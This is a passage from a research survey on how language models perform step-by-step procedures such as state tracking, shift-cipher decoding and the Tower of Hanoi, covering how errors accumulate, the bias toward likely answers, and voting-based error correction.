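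Activation patching showed a split between attention and MLPs similar to the iteration head's. Some attention heads brought the next input to the position of the last state, and the MLPs in the last three layers did most of the computation of the new state. The final MLP alone accounted for 72% of the increase in that state's score.

A *transition table* gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. With 60 possible states and 60 possible inputs, it has 3,600 entries, and each state is the right result for exactly 60 of them. For every neuron in the final MLP, Zhang and colleagues took the 60 combinations for which it contributed most to the right result and compared them with the 60 that lead to each state. They assigned the neuron to a state if the two sets had an F1 score of at least 0.2, where a perfect match scores 1 and random choice would score 0.017.

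By this standard, they could assign 90% of the neurons to a state. Only about 15.5% matched a state perfectly, so most neurons respond to some of the right combinations and some wrong ones. This resembles the bag of heuristics that Llama 3 uses for short sums, but their combined output is far more reliable, probably because the problem is smaller. Training can cover all 3,600 combinations many times, whereas Llama3-8B must handle about half a million possible subtractions among the numbers it stores as single tokens.

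Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the model treats different histories alike when they lead to the same state. Let *N* and *N*′ be the sets of neurons that are active on two prompts. If the prompts lead to the same state, they measure

compression = |*N* ∩ *N*′| / |*N* ∪ *N*′|,

the share of active neurons that the prompts have in common. If the prompts lead to different states, they measure

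distinction = 1 − |*N* ∩ *N*′| / |*N* ∪ *N*′|.

Both metrics averaged close to 1 at every step, in models with 124 million and 744 million parameters. The researchers conclude that the model has reconstructed the automaton, but the metrics are weaker evidence than they look because the neurons are right next to the output. Any model that reliably writes the correct state needs similar activity in those neurons before the same token and different activity before different tokens, however it worked out the state.

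Another test better supports the idea that the model uses a transition table. Zhang and colleagues divided the possible inputs into groups, trained the model on lists that each drew on a single group, and tested it on lists that mixed groups. The transformer with written states made no mistakes, while the LSTM failed despite doing well on familiar lists. Every combination of input and state had occurred in training, so a transition table would be enough to handle the mixed lists, but patterns learned from whole lists would not.

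### Changing a written state

If the model looks up each new state from the last one, an error in the last state should make the next one wrong, but an error further back should make no difference. Zhang and colleagues found both effects. The model's next state was still almost always right when a state further back in the trace was wrong, but it was right only 1.7% of the time when the state immediately before it was wrong.

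The researchers could train away this dependence on the written state. After they added traces with wrong states to the training data, the model got the next state right 89.6% of the time even when the last one was wrong. It used attention to retrieve the correct state from its activations at the previous position, where it had computed that state before the researchers inserted the wrong one. When they blocked this route in the final layer, probes could no longer find the correct next state. A model can therefore write out a correct procedure and still keep a second record of the state in its activations.

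Models can also learn to leave steps out. When Zhang and colleagues randomly removed states from the training traces, probes found the next three states at a single position, with the later states appearing in later layers. Suppressing the first of these states made the second disappear too. So this model computed several steps in order within one forward pass, unlike the models Li, Guo and Andreas studied.

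### Longer lists than in training

Zhang and colleagues trained a model with written states on lists of up to 20 items and tested it on longer lists. They counted an answer as correct only if every state was right.

| Length of list | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with written states | 99% | 98.3% | 86.8% | 52.7% | 24% | 8.8% | 0% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

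A transition table has the same entries at step 25 as at step 5, so missing entries can't explain this. The model may instead fail to fetch the right input, since finding its place in the list is the part of the procedure that changes with length. The researchers' analysis is compatible with this explanation. The right neurons became less active at steps beyond the training range, but their activity sometimes recovered near the end of a list that the model still got wrong, so the researchers doubt that the neurons are the main limit. They also found that the model uses partly different neurons for the same state at different steps, which a pure table would not require.

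Liu and colleagues avoided the problem on parity and nested brackets by training transformers to write out the states and biasing their attention toward recent tokens. These models remained perfectly accurate on strings longer than any in training. Written steps can therefore support a method that works at new lengths, but a model may need help to learn one.

### Variables, rooms and program code

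Large language models have to track states in ordinary text and code, usually without special training. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a test with four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, variables keep their first value. At the second, new values replace old ones, as in "x = 4". At the third, variables change by a fixed amount, as in "x = x + 5". At the hardest, variables exchange values, which amounts to shuffling them. StateBench also presents the same problems using people changing rooms, painted cubes and spreadsheet cells.

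Four commercial models from September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did well on the first two levels. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. Judging by the typical length of StateBench's prompts, this is very roughly 400 to 4,000 changes. The third level has a fixed-depth shortcut in theory, so the failures don't follow the boundary between TC0 and NC1. The test doesn't compare answers with and without written steps, so the models might have written out the states and made a mistake, or tried to avoid writing thousands of them.

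Smaller models struggled at much shorter lengths. Two open Olmo 3 models with 7 billion parameters, asked to pick the right final state out of five, did no better than chance on exchanges at any length. Transformers that the researchers trained from scratch didn't fully learn exchanges even at the lengths used in training. The transformers that Li and colleagues trained on shuffles did better, perhaps because their training included the right state after every item.

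The wording of a problem also mattered. On the easiest level, small models were almost perfect when the problem used the phrase "special magic numbers", which comes from an existing test of long-context memory, but close to chance when the same problem was about spreadsheet cells. A general procedure for tracking values shouldn't depend on what the values are called, so these models probably rely on familiar phrasing, at least to get started.

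Real programs also require the harder kinds of tracking. Many samples in CruxEval, a collection of short Python functions, are highly *sensitive*, meaning that changing a variable at almost any step could change the output. For such programs, a model can't simply find the last assigned value.

The small models trained on written states come close to running an explicit procedure. They look up each new state with neurons that are individually imprecise but reliable together, and attention selects the next input by its position in the list. They depend on the state they have just written, unless training teaches them to work around errors. The lookup seems more reliable than the models' ability to keep their place, which fails soon after the lists become longer than those in the training data. So far, the only evidence about the commercial models comes from their answers, which don't show which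 part of the procedure fails.

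## Shift ciphers, where written steps still lean on likely answers

A shift cipher disguises a message by moving every letter the same number of places forward in the alphabet, returning to *a* after *z*. To decode it, we move every letter back by the same amount. Each letter can be decoded independently, unlike the steps in state tracking, so in theory a transformer could decode them all in parallel. Researchers use the task because they can vary how far the letters move, how common the cipher is and how likely the decoded word is, and see which of these affects a model's accuracy.

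A shift of *k* places is called rot-*k*. The table decodes the rot-13 text "fgnl", numbering the letters from 1 to 26.

| Letter | Position | Minus 13 | Plus 26 if below 1 | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 6 | −7 | 19 | s |
| g | 7 | −6 | 20 | t |
| n | 14 | 1 | 1 | a |
| l | 12 | −1 | 25 | y |

The word is "stay". Since the alphabet wraps around, moving *k* places back is the same as moving 26 − *k* places forward. Decoding rot-25 therefore takes one move forward per letter, while decoding rot-13 takes 13 moves in either direction.

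### What each method would predict

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, worked out how accuracy should vary with the size of the shift if a model used different methods:

- **Exact reasoning.** Accuracy should be 100% at every shift.
- **Memorisation.** Accuracy should follow how often each shift appears online. It should peak at 13, because internet forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.
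- **Noisy reasoning.** The model follows the right procedure, but each small move can go wrong. Accuracy should fall as the number of moves grows, and recover towards 25 if the model takes the shorter way round.

To see how steep the decline could be, suppose that each move succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The model then decodes a seven-letter word correctly with probability

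*p*^(7*m*), where *m* = min(*k*, 26 − *k*).

If *p* is 0.99, accuracy is 93% at rot-1 and rot-25 but only 40% at rot-13, where memorisation would produce a peak. These moves would happen inside the network, since the trace shows only the resulting letter.

Prabhakar and colleagues also considered that a model might lean towards likely answers, which would make common words easier to decode than nonsense at any shift. A model could combine several of these methods.

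### GPT-4 in 2024

The models tested were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. All three are old now, and none was a reasoning model. The correct answers were seven-letter strings, sorted into five groups by the probability that GPT-2, an earlier model, assigned them. The most likely group included "mariner" and "shrines", and the least likely included "xcbrouw". GPT-4 had to decode 100 strings from each group at each of the 25 shifts.

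When GPT-4 answered directly, it got nothing right at most shifts. When the prompt showed how to decode one letter per line, its average accuracy rose to 32%. Accuracy fell from rot-1 to rot-12, jumped at rot-13 and recovered towards rot-25, a pattern with features of both noisy reasoning and memorisation. The other two models showed similar trends. In a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed, the number of moves, the shift's frequency online and the probability of the answer all mattered.

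Some of the noise was systematic. To decode rot-21, a model can move each letter 21 places back or 5 forward, but GPT-4 sometimes moved letters 5 places back, as if combining the direction of one method with the distance of the other.

GPT-4 was almost perfect at an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the subtraction and the wrapping round. The numbers also gave it no familiar word to produce in place of the correct answer. A third prompt had GPT-4 convert each letter to a number, subtract and convert back. This improved accuracy, which still peaked at a shift of 13.

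### When the answer departs from the steps

After decoding the letters one by one, GPT-4 had to join them into a word. Prabhakar and colleagues checked whether the letters and the final answer were right, for 100 strings in each row:

| Answer | Shift | Both right | Only letters right | Only answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Likely | 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
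| Unlikely | 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Unlikely | 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

For likely words in rot-13, 55 of the 70 correct answers came after written steps with at least one wrong letter. For unlikely strings in rot-4, GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly in its steps 21 times, but gave a different final answer in 14 of those cases.

We can think of the last line as a compromise between the written letters *s* and the probability of each candidate word *w*:

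P(*w* | *s*) ∝ P(*s* | *w*) · P(*w*).

If the model has written S, T, A, Z, then "staz" fits the letters best, but the model may still answer "stay" because that word is much more common. This helps if the Z was a mistake but causes an error if the correct answer was "staz".

The counts suggest that this bias towards likely answers mainly affected the last line. GPT-4 decoded all the letters correctly about as often for unlikely strings as for likely words. In rot-4, it did so for 21 unlikely strings and 26 likely words, and in rot-13, for 16 of each. The letters were also less accurate in rot-13 than in rot-4, as expected if the reasoning is noisy, but the final answers were more accurate. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had memorised how to decode rot-13 text directly and could use this to correct bad steps.

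However, they also report that, across all shifts, GPT-4's answers were generally less accurate than the letters it had written. This doesn't fit the table's counts for likely words, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

### Altering the steps

GPT-4 often gave the right answer after writing wrong letters, so Prabhakar and colleagues tested whether it needed to write the letters. They told it to follow the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. Accuracy fell to about the level of answering directly, even when they asked GPT-4 to think of each correct letter without writing it. Many of its answers were high-probability words related to the topic, such as "encryption" and "Javascript".

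The written letters therefore mattered even though they were unreliable. A few correct letters out of seven can be enough to identify a familiar word. Like the dots that Wei and colleagues tried, the asterisks gave the model extra forward passes but led to little or no improvement.

In a separate test, the researchers put errors into the worked example in the prompt. They replaced its decoded letters with random ones, or described rot-13 but demonstrated rot-14. GPT-4 did about as well as before, so it apparently took the format from the example and could already decode the cipher.

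### What training for reasoning changed in o1

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) explains why we should expect language models to favor likely text. They learn mainly by predicting which token is likely to come next, and this can affect their output even when a task has only one right answer. On an earlier cipher test, GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

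OpenAI trained o1 to reason as well as to predict text, but the preview version still showed this effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between the two was no narrower than GPT-4's.

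The advantage of common ciphers shrank with o1. It did about equally well on rot-13 and the much rarer rot-12 when the answer was likely, and did better on rot-13 only when the answer was less likely. Even where accuracy was almost the same, o1 used far more reasoning tokens on rot-12, and it also tended to use more on unlikely answers. Two tasks can therefore differ in difficulty even when a reasoning model is similarly accurate on both, because the model can make up for the difference by writing more.

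McCoy and colleagues could count the tokens in o1's private traces but not read them. They suggest two possible reasons why o1 is still biased towards likely answers. The model may favour likely text as it writes each step, which would affect the step function. Or it may consider several lines of reasoning and favour one that leads to a plausible answer, which would affect the step choice.

### Later models

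Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found that GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, decoded real words much more accurately than nonsense. At shifts of 3, 6 and 9, it decoded 100%, 80% and 68% of texts made of real words, but only 28%, 40% and 32% of nonsense texts. There were only 25 texts of each kind, so the differences between shifts are less reliable than the gap between words and nonsense.

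Their tests of two reasoning models suggest how the pull toward likely answers can affect checking. QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, often questioned its decoded text because the text was nonsense, and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1, which was given only one nonsense text to decode, found the right answer but repeatedly expressed doubt about it because the result "does not make sense in English". Checking whether a decoded message makes sense is usually a good idea, but here it led the models to question a correct procedure.

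R1 also failed all five times it tried to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3. In four attempts, the only errors were neighbouring letters in the wrong order, as in "copthz" for "coptzh". Musawi and Lu report that its intermediate steps could be correct even when the final answer was wrong. The correct answer and these wrong ones are all nonsense, so a pull towards English words doesn't obviously explain the errors. Some mistakes in the final answer may be copying errors.

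Reasoning models did much better on longer, more ordinary texts than GPT-4 had on single words, but they did not always beat models without reasoning training. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave models three examples of a cipher and asked them to decode a new text. Texts in the benchmark averaged 134 characters. On rot-13, o1 decoded 60% of the texts without error and DeepSeek-R1 decoded 73%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, decoded 83%. If errors were independent, a score of 60% would mean roughly one wrong character in 260. However, the texts were mostly meaningful English, so the models could have used likely wording to help decode them.

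*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports the most recent results with the original cipher words. When simply told to reason step by step, GPT-4o got 79.5% right over all 25 shifts. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, got 93.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 98.4% at its highest. The higher average leaves little room for a broad decline with the number of moves or a large peak at 13, so both effects had nearly disappeared for this model and these words.

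However, Chen and colleagues used only the most likely group of words, so we can't tell from their results whether o3-mini would do worse on strings like "xcbrouw". Models clearly still favoured likely answers after the first round of training for reasoning, but we don't yet know whether the strongest models of 2026 do.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, found a related bias in three small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. They gave the models random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters give no evidence for any particular shift, but each model consistently rated some shifts as more likely than others. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a shift of 3, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses it. The experiment tested which cipher a model expects, not how it decodes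 a known one, and larger models may behave differently.

### A noisy procedure or a guess guided by letters

These results may be evidence of a real but unreliable procedure. GPT-4 decoded some strings that it had almost certainly never seen, its accuracy depended on the number of moves, and it needed the letters it had written. On this reading, training for reasoning removed most of the noise from the procedure, which would explain o3-mini's near-perfect scores. *A model of errors in transformers* supports a similar view of other repetitive tasks, attributing mistakes to small errors in attention even when the prompt supplies the algorithm.

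The other reading gives more weight to the pull toward likely answers. GPT-4 used the letters it had written to guess a likely word, ignored them when they spelled something implausible, and did unusually well on the cipher it had seen most often. Accuracy could fall with larger shifts even if the network did not move through the alphabet one place at a time, because it could have memorised which letters are close together, with weaker associations between letters further apart. Prabhakar and colleagues inferred the moves from accuracy, not from the network's activations. On this reading, each step could still be a heuristic lookup, similar to how some neurons respond to patterns in short sums.

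The two readings are compatible, and the experiments with GPT-4 support parts of both. GPT-4 went through the letters in the right order, and its answer depended both on the steps it wrote and on which output was likely. When the correct output was an unlikely string, the answer was therefore less reliable than the steps. GPT-4 could also arrive at a likely word despite errors in its steps, so a correct answer was poor evidence that the steps were correct.

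Editing one letter in a model's own trace would help measure the balance. Suppose a model has decoded "stay" letter by letter, and before it writes the answer we change either the T to an L or the Y to a Z. If it simply joins the letters, it should answer "slay" after the first edit and "staz" after the second. If it favours likely words, it should follow the edit to "slay" more often than the edit to "staz". If it gets the answer directly from the cipher text, it should tend to write "stay" in both cases.

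## Tower of Hanoi and the running of long procedures

Decoding a seven-letter word takes only a few steps, so a model can often do it correctly even if each step is a little unreliable. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has equally simple rules, but its solution can take thousands of moves, and a single illegal move makes the solution invalid. The puzzle is therefore a good test of how long a model can keep following a procedure.

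The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of *N* disks, with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the whole stack from peg A to peg C. The player moves one disk at a time, always from the top of a stack, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

The usual solution is recursive, which means that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller versions of it:

1. Move the top *N* − 1 disks from A to B.
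2. Move the largest disk from A to C.
3. Move the *N* − 1 disks from B to C.

If M(*N*) is the number of moves, then M(*N*) = 2M(*N* − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, two take three, three take seven, and *N* disks take 2ᴺ − 1. No solution is shorter, because the largest disk can't move until all the others are on a single peg. The table gives the moves for three disks, with disk 1 the smallest and each stack written from bottom to top.

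| Move | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 3 2 1 | – | – |
| Disk 1 to C | 3 2 | – | 1 |
| Disk 2 to B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Disk 1 to B | 3 | 2 1 | – |
| Disk 3 to C | – | 2 1 | 3 |
| Disk 1 to A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Disk 2 to C | 1 | – | 3 2 |
| Disk 1 to C | – | – | 3 2 1 |

A player can produce the same moves without thinking about recursion. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Because the rule is fixed, each step is easy as long as the player knows where the disks are.

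### The collapse that Apple reported

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

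"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was almost perfect with five disks (31 moves), but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight.

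More surprisingly, the traces grew longer with the size of the puzzle but began to shrink near the point of collapse, most clearly in o3-mini, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues also added the recursive algorithm to the prompt, expecting that following a solution would be easier than finding one. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers concluded that current methods may face fundamental barriers to generalisable reasoning.

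Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help, which suggests that their problem wasn't a lack of the right algorithm. The same test on Checker Jumping is less informative because the algorithm in that prompt was a backtracking search, which tries moves until something works, so the model still had to find the solution.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and scoring

Within days, Alex Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment had mistaken practical limits for failures of reasoning. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. A move takes about ten tokens, so a full solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that the Claude and DeepSeek models could use. Someone who repeated the test had also seen a model stop partway with the comment "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here", which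 an automatic scorer counts as a failure to solve the puzzle.

Lawsen's most damaging criticism was that the original experiment included unsolvable cases of River Crossing and scored the models as having failed them. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This is good evidence that the models could state the algorithm, but programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks, and writing one doesn't require a model to carry out the 32,767 moves.

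In response, Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to drop Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. They pointed out that models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. They also answered the argument about output limits by noting that a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models may misjudge how much they can write.

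Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They divided the Tower of Hanoi into stages and asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, so long outputs can't be the whole explanation. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model did very well with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 crossings. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. River Crossing can therefore be hard even when the solution is short, because the right steps are hard to choose, while the Tower of Hanoi is hard mainly because its solution is long.

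### How small errors add up

As in the estimates for shuffles and shift ciphers, suppose that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, with independent errors and no corrections. It gets *n* steps right with probability

P(no errors) = *p*ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.999, a model solves the 10-disk puzzle with probability 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. For an even chance of success over *n* moves, *p*ⁿ must equal ½, which gives an error rate of about (ln 2)/*n*. For 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, this is about seven errors in ten million moves.

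| Disks | Moves | Success if *p* = 0.99 | Success if *p* = 0.999 | Error rate for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 1 in 45 |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 1 in 370 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 1 in 1.5 million |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at one size would succeed 81% of the time with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. Plotted against the number of disks, accuracy appears to collapse suddenly, although the model is no worse at any single move.

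A later study of nine puzzles, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), found abrupt falls in accuracy in a group of models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers took this as a sign of brittle heuristics, reasoning that a model following an algorithm should get worse gradually. But they also use the *p*ⁿ formula, which predicts a sharp fall even for a model that follows the right algorithm and makes occasional mistakes, so the shape of the curve can't distinguish these explanations.

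The formula doesn't fit all the evidence. If the error rate were constant, the first error should come at about the same move in puzzles of different sizes. Yet Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude could get through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but fail before move 50 with 12. Chance may explain some of this difference, but the error rate may also depend on the size of the puzzle.

In *A model of errors in transformers*, the independent formula also fitted poorly. That experiment gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 a simple rule for choosing the disk at each move, and asked for the first *c* moves of a 10-disk puzzle. The disks had shuffled labels, so the models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, but it followed the curve

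accuracy = P(*z*₁² + … + *z*_q² < *q* / (*rc*²)),

where the *z*s are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The idea is that attention puts a little weight on irrelevant tokens, and the resulting errors grow with the length of the task until they push the model to a wrong token. The number *r* measures the noise, and *q* is the number of directions in which the output can go wrong. Smaller errors disappear when the model writes a token, as Nye and colleagues expected of written results. On this account, the collapse comes from accumulated noise and not from a failure to reason. The good fit supports that reading, but it is indirect evidence about attention, since the researchers inferred the noise from the models' answers.

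### Errors that lead to more errors

Errors may also depend on each other in a simpler way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) introduces a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists many common words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, even though the researchers judged each addition separately, so an earlier error didn't count against later turns.

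The growing length of the text could explain this, but so could the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length did matter. It fell further as the share of errors rose. Length alone had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but they still made more mistakes after a history of mistakes. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may treat a string of wrong answers as a pattern to continue.

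Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards right answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that these models don't see their reasoning traces from earlier turns and didn't refer back to their earlier answers when working on a new one. Removing the history also helped models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

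Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps at a required accuracy of 80%, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the *p*ⁿ formula, GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. That would give it a 90% chance of solving a 10-disk puzzle if moving disks were as easy as adding numbers, and almost no chance of solving a 20-disk puzzle. But a model can add a list of numbers in any order, or in parallel, so the task is less demanding than one in which each step depends on the last.

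A model that notices its mistakes can do much better than *p*ⁿ. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability *q*, and a contaminated one recovers with probability *r* or fails for good with probability *b*. An error is then fatal with probability *b*/(*r* + *b*), which makes the rate of fatal errors about

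*q* · *b*/(*r* + *b*).

If recovery is nine times as likely as permanent failure, only one error in ten is fatal. For 10 disks and one error per thousand moves, this would raise the chance of success from 36% to about 90%.

Models may not recover from errors they make during a long procedure. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on written arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Accuracy was on average about 43 percentage points lower for the longest procedures than for the shortest, and models very rarely corrected a wrong answer before finishing.

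### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports solving the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. The model ran separately for each move. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to write the next move and the new position. An ordinary program then passed that position to the next run. Each prompt was therefore short, contained the complete state and included no history of mistakes.

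The model's error rate on a single move was on the order of one in a thousand, which would still make success practically impossible over a million moves. So the model answered each step repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

To see why this works, suppose that there is only one wrong alternative. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by *k*, there is a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong answer wins by *k*. The two sequences differ only in having *k* more right votes or *k* more wrong ones, so their probabilities are in the ratio *p*ᵏ to (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The right answer therefore wins with probability

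*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.999, a two-vote lead reduces errors to about one decision in a million, which gives a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A three-vote lead reduces them to about one in a billion and raises that chance to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

The calculation assumes that errors in repeated answers are independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and it got no step wrong both times. They also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were more often wrong and tended to go wrong on the same steps. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

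This is strong evidence that an unreliable step function can support a very long procedure if something corrects its errors. It is much weaker evidence that the model can run the procedure by itself, because people divided the task into single moves and wrote the strategy, and an ordinary program ran the loop. GPT-4.1 mini only had to apply a rule to the current position at each of the million steps.

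### Steps that voting can't fix

Voting on a step makes things worse if the model gets that step wrong more than half the time, because extra votes then favor the same wrong move. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) looked for such steps in the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, again with the best strategy in the prompt. In the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step with up to 12 disks, so voting could correct its errors. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. GPT-5.2 also had such steps, in larger puzzles.

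Different steps were hard for different models, so the puzzle alone doesn't explain the difficulty. We might expect this if the step function is a set of heuristics that fails on particular positions, although Pushkin and Abbé did not examine the networks. We would not expect an exact implementation of the strategy to fail repeatedly on one position and succeed on almost all the others.

The remedy was to have the model write the next eight moves whenever the votes on a move disagreed, starting once from the current position and once from the one before it. The system then voted on the move where these sequences overlapped. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With this method, o4-mini solved Checker Jumping with 13 checkers on each side, which takes 195 moves. When it made every move in isolation, it failed with more than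 11 per side.

### From puzzles to proofs

More recent models still fail at some long procedures when they can't use tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus on problems built from logical circuits of increasing depth. At a depth of 127, each got 3 out of 100 right, and at 255, Sol got one and Opus none. When Sol could run code, it got 88% right. This resembles Lawsen's result with programs, except that Sol also had to get the right answer from the code.

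Yet models have also produced long arguments without errors. Quanta Magazine contrasts Apple's paper with the gold medals that reasoning models soon won at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the results of late 2026 go much further. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes a few weeks in which AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. They also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson notes that the companies have repeatedly backed such results with certificates in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every inference and rejects the proof if any is invalid.

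These proofs settle one part of the dispute, because models could not have produced them if small errors inevitably ruined long chains. People also could not have supplied the full strategy, as they did for the million-move puzzle, because nobody knew how to solve these problems. Sinha and colleagues trace the assumptions behind *p*ⁿ to a 2023 talk in which the computer scientist Yann LeCun used them to argue that language models of this kind are doomed.

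We can't infer from the proofs how reliable a single step is. A checker lets a model detect a wrong line and try again, which raises the recovery rate *r* without lowering the error rate *q*. The finished proof doesn't include failed attempts, so a model that makes many mistakes and catches them could produce the same proof as one that makes almost none.

These results also don't show how the model found the proof, because Lean checks only the argument. The model may have followed a dependable search procedure, perhaps one learned through reinforcement learning. Or heuristics may have suggested many steps, from which repeated checking selected the valid ones. To tell which happened, researchers would need the failed attempts and the model's activations as well as the proof.

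## Mazes solved with wrong traces, and dots in place of steps

To test whether the content of written steps contributes to the answer, researchers have replaced the steps with irrelevant text, such as the steps of a different problem or a row of dots. In some cases, models still did much better than when they answered immediately.

### A* search on a small grid

Mazes are convenient for this test because a program can check every step of a trace. A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path. It gives each cell *n* a score

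*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

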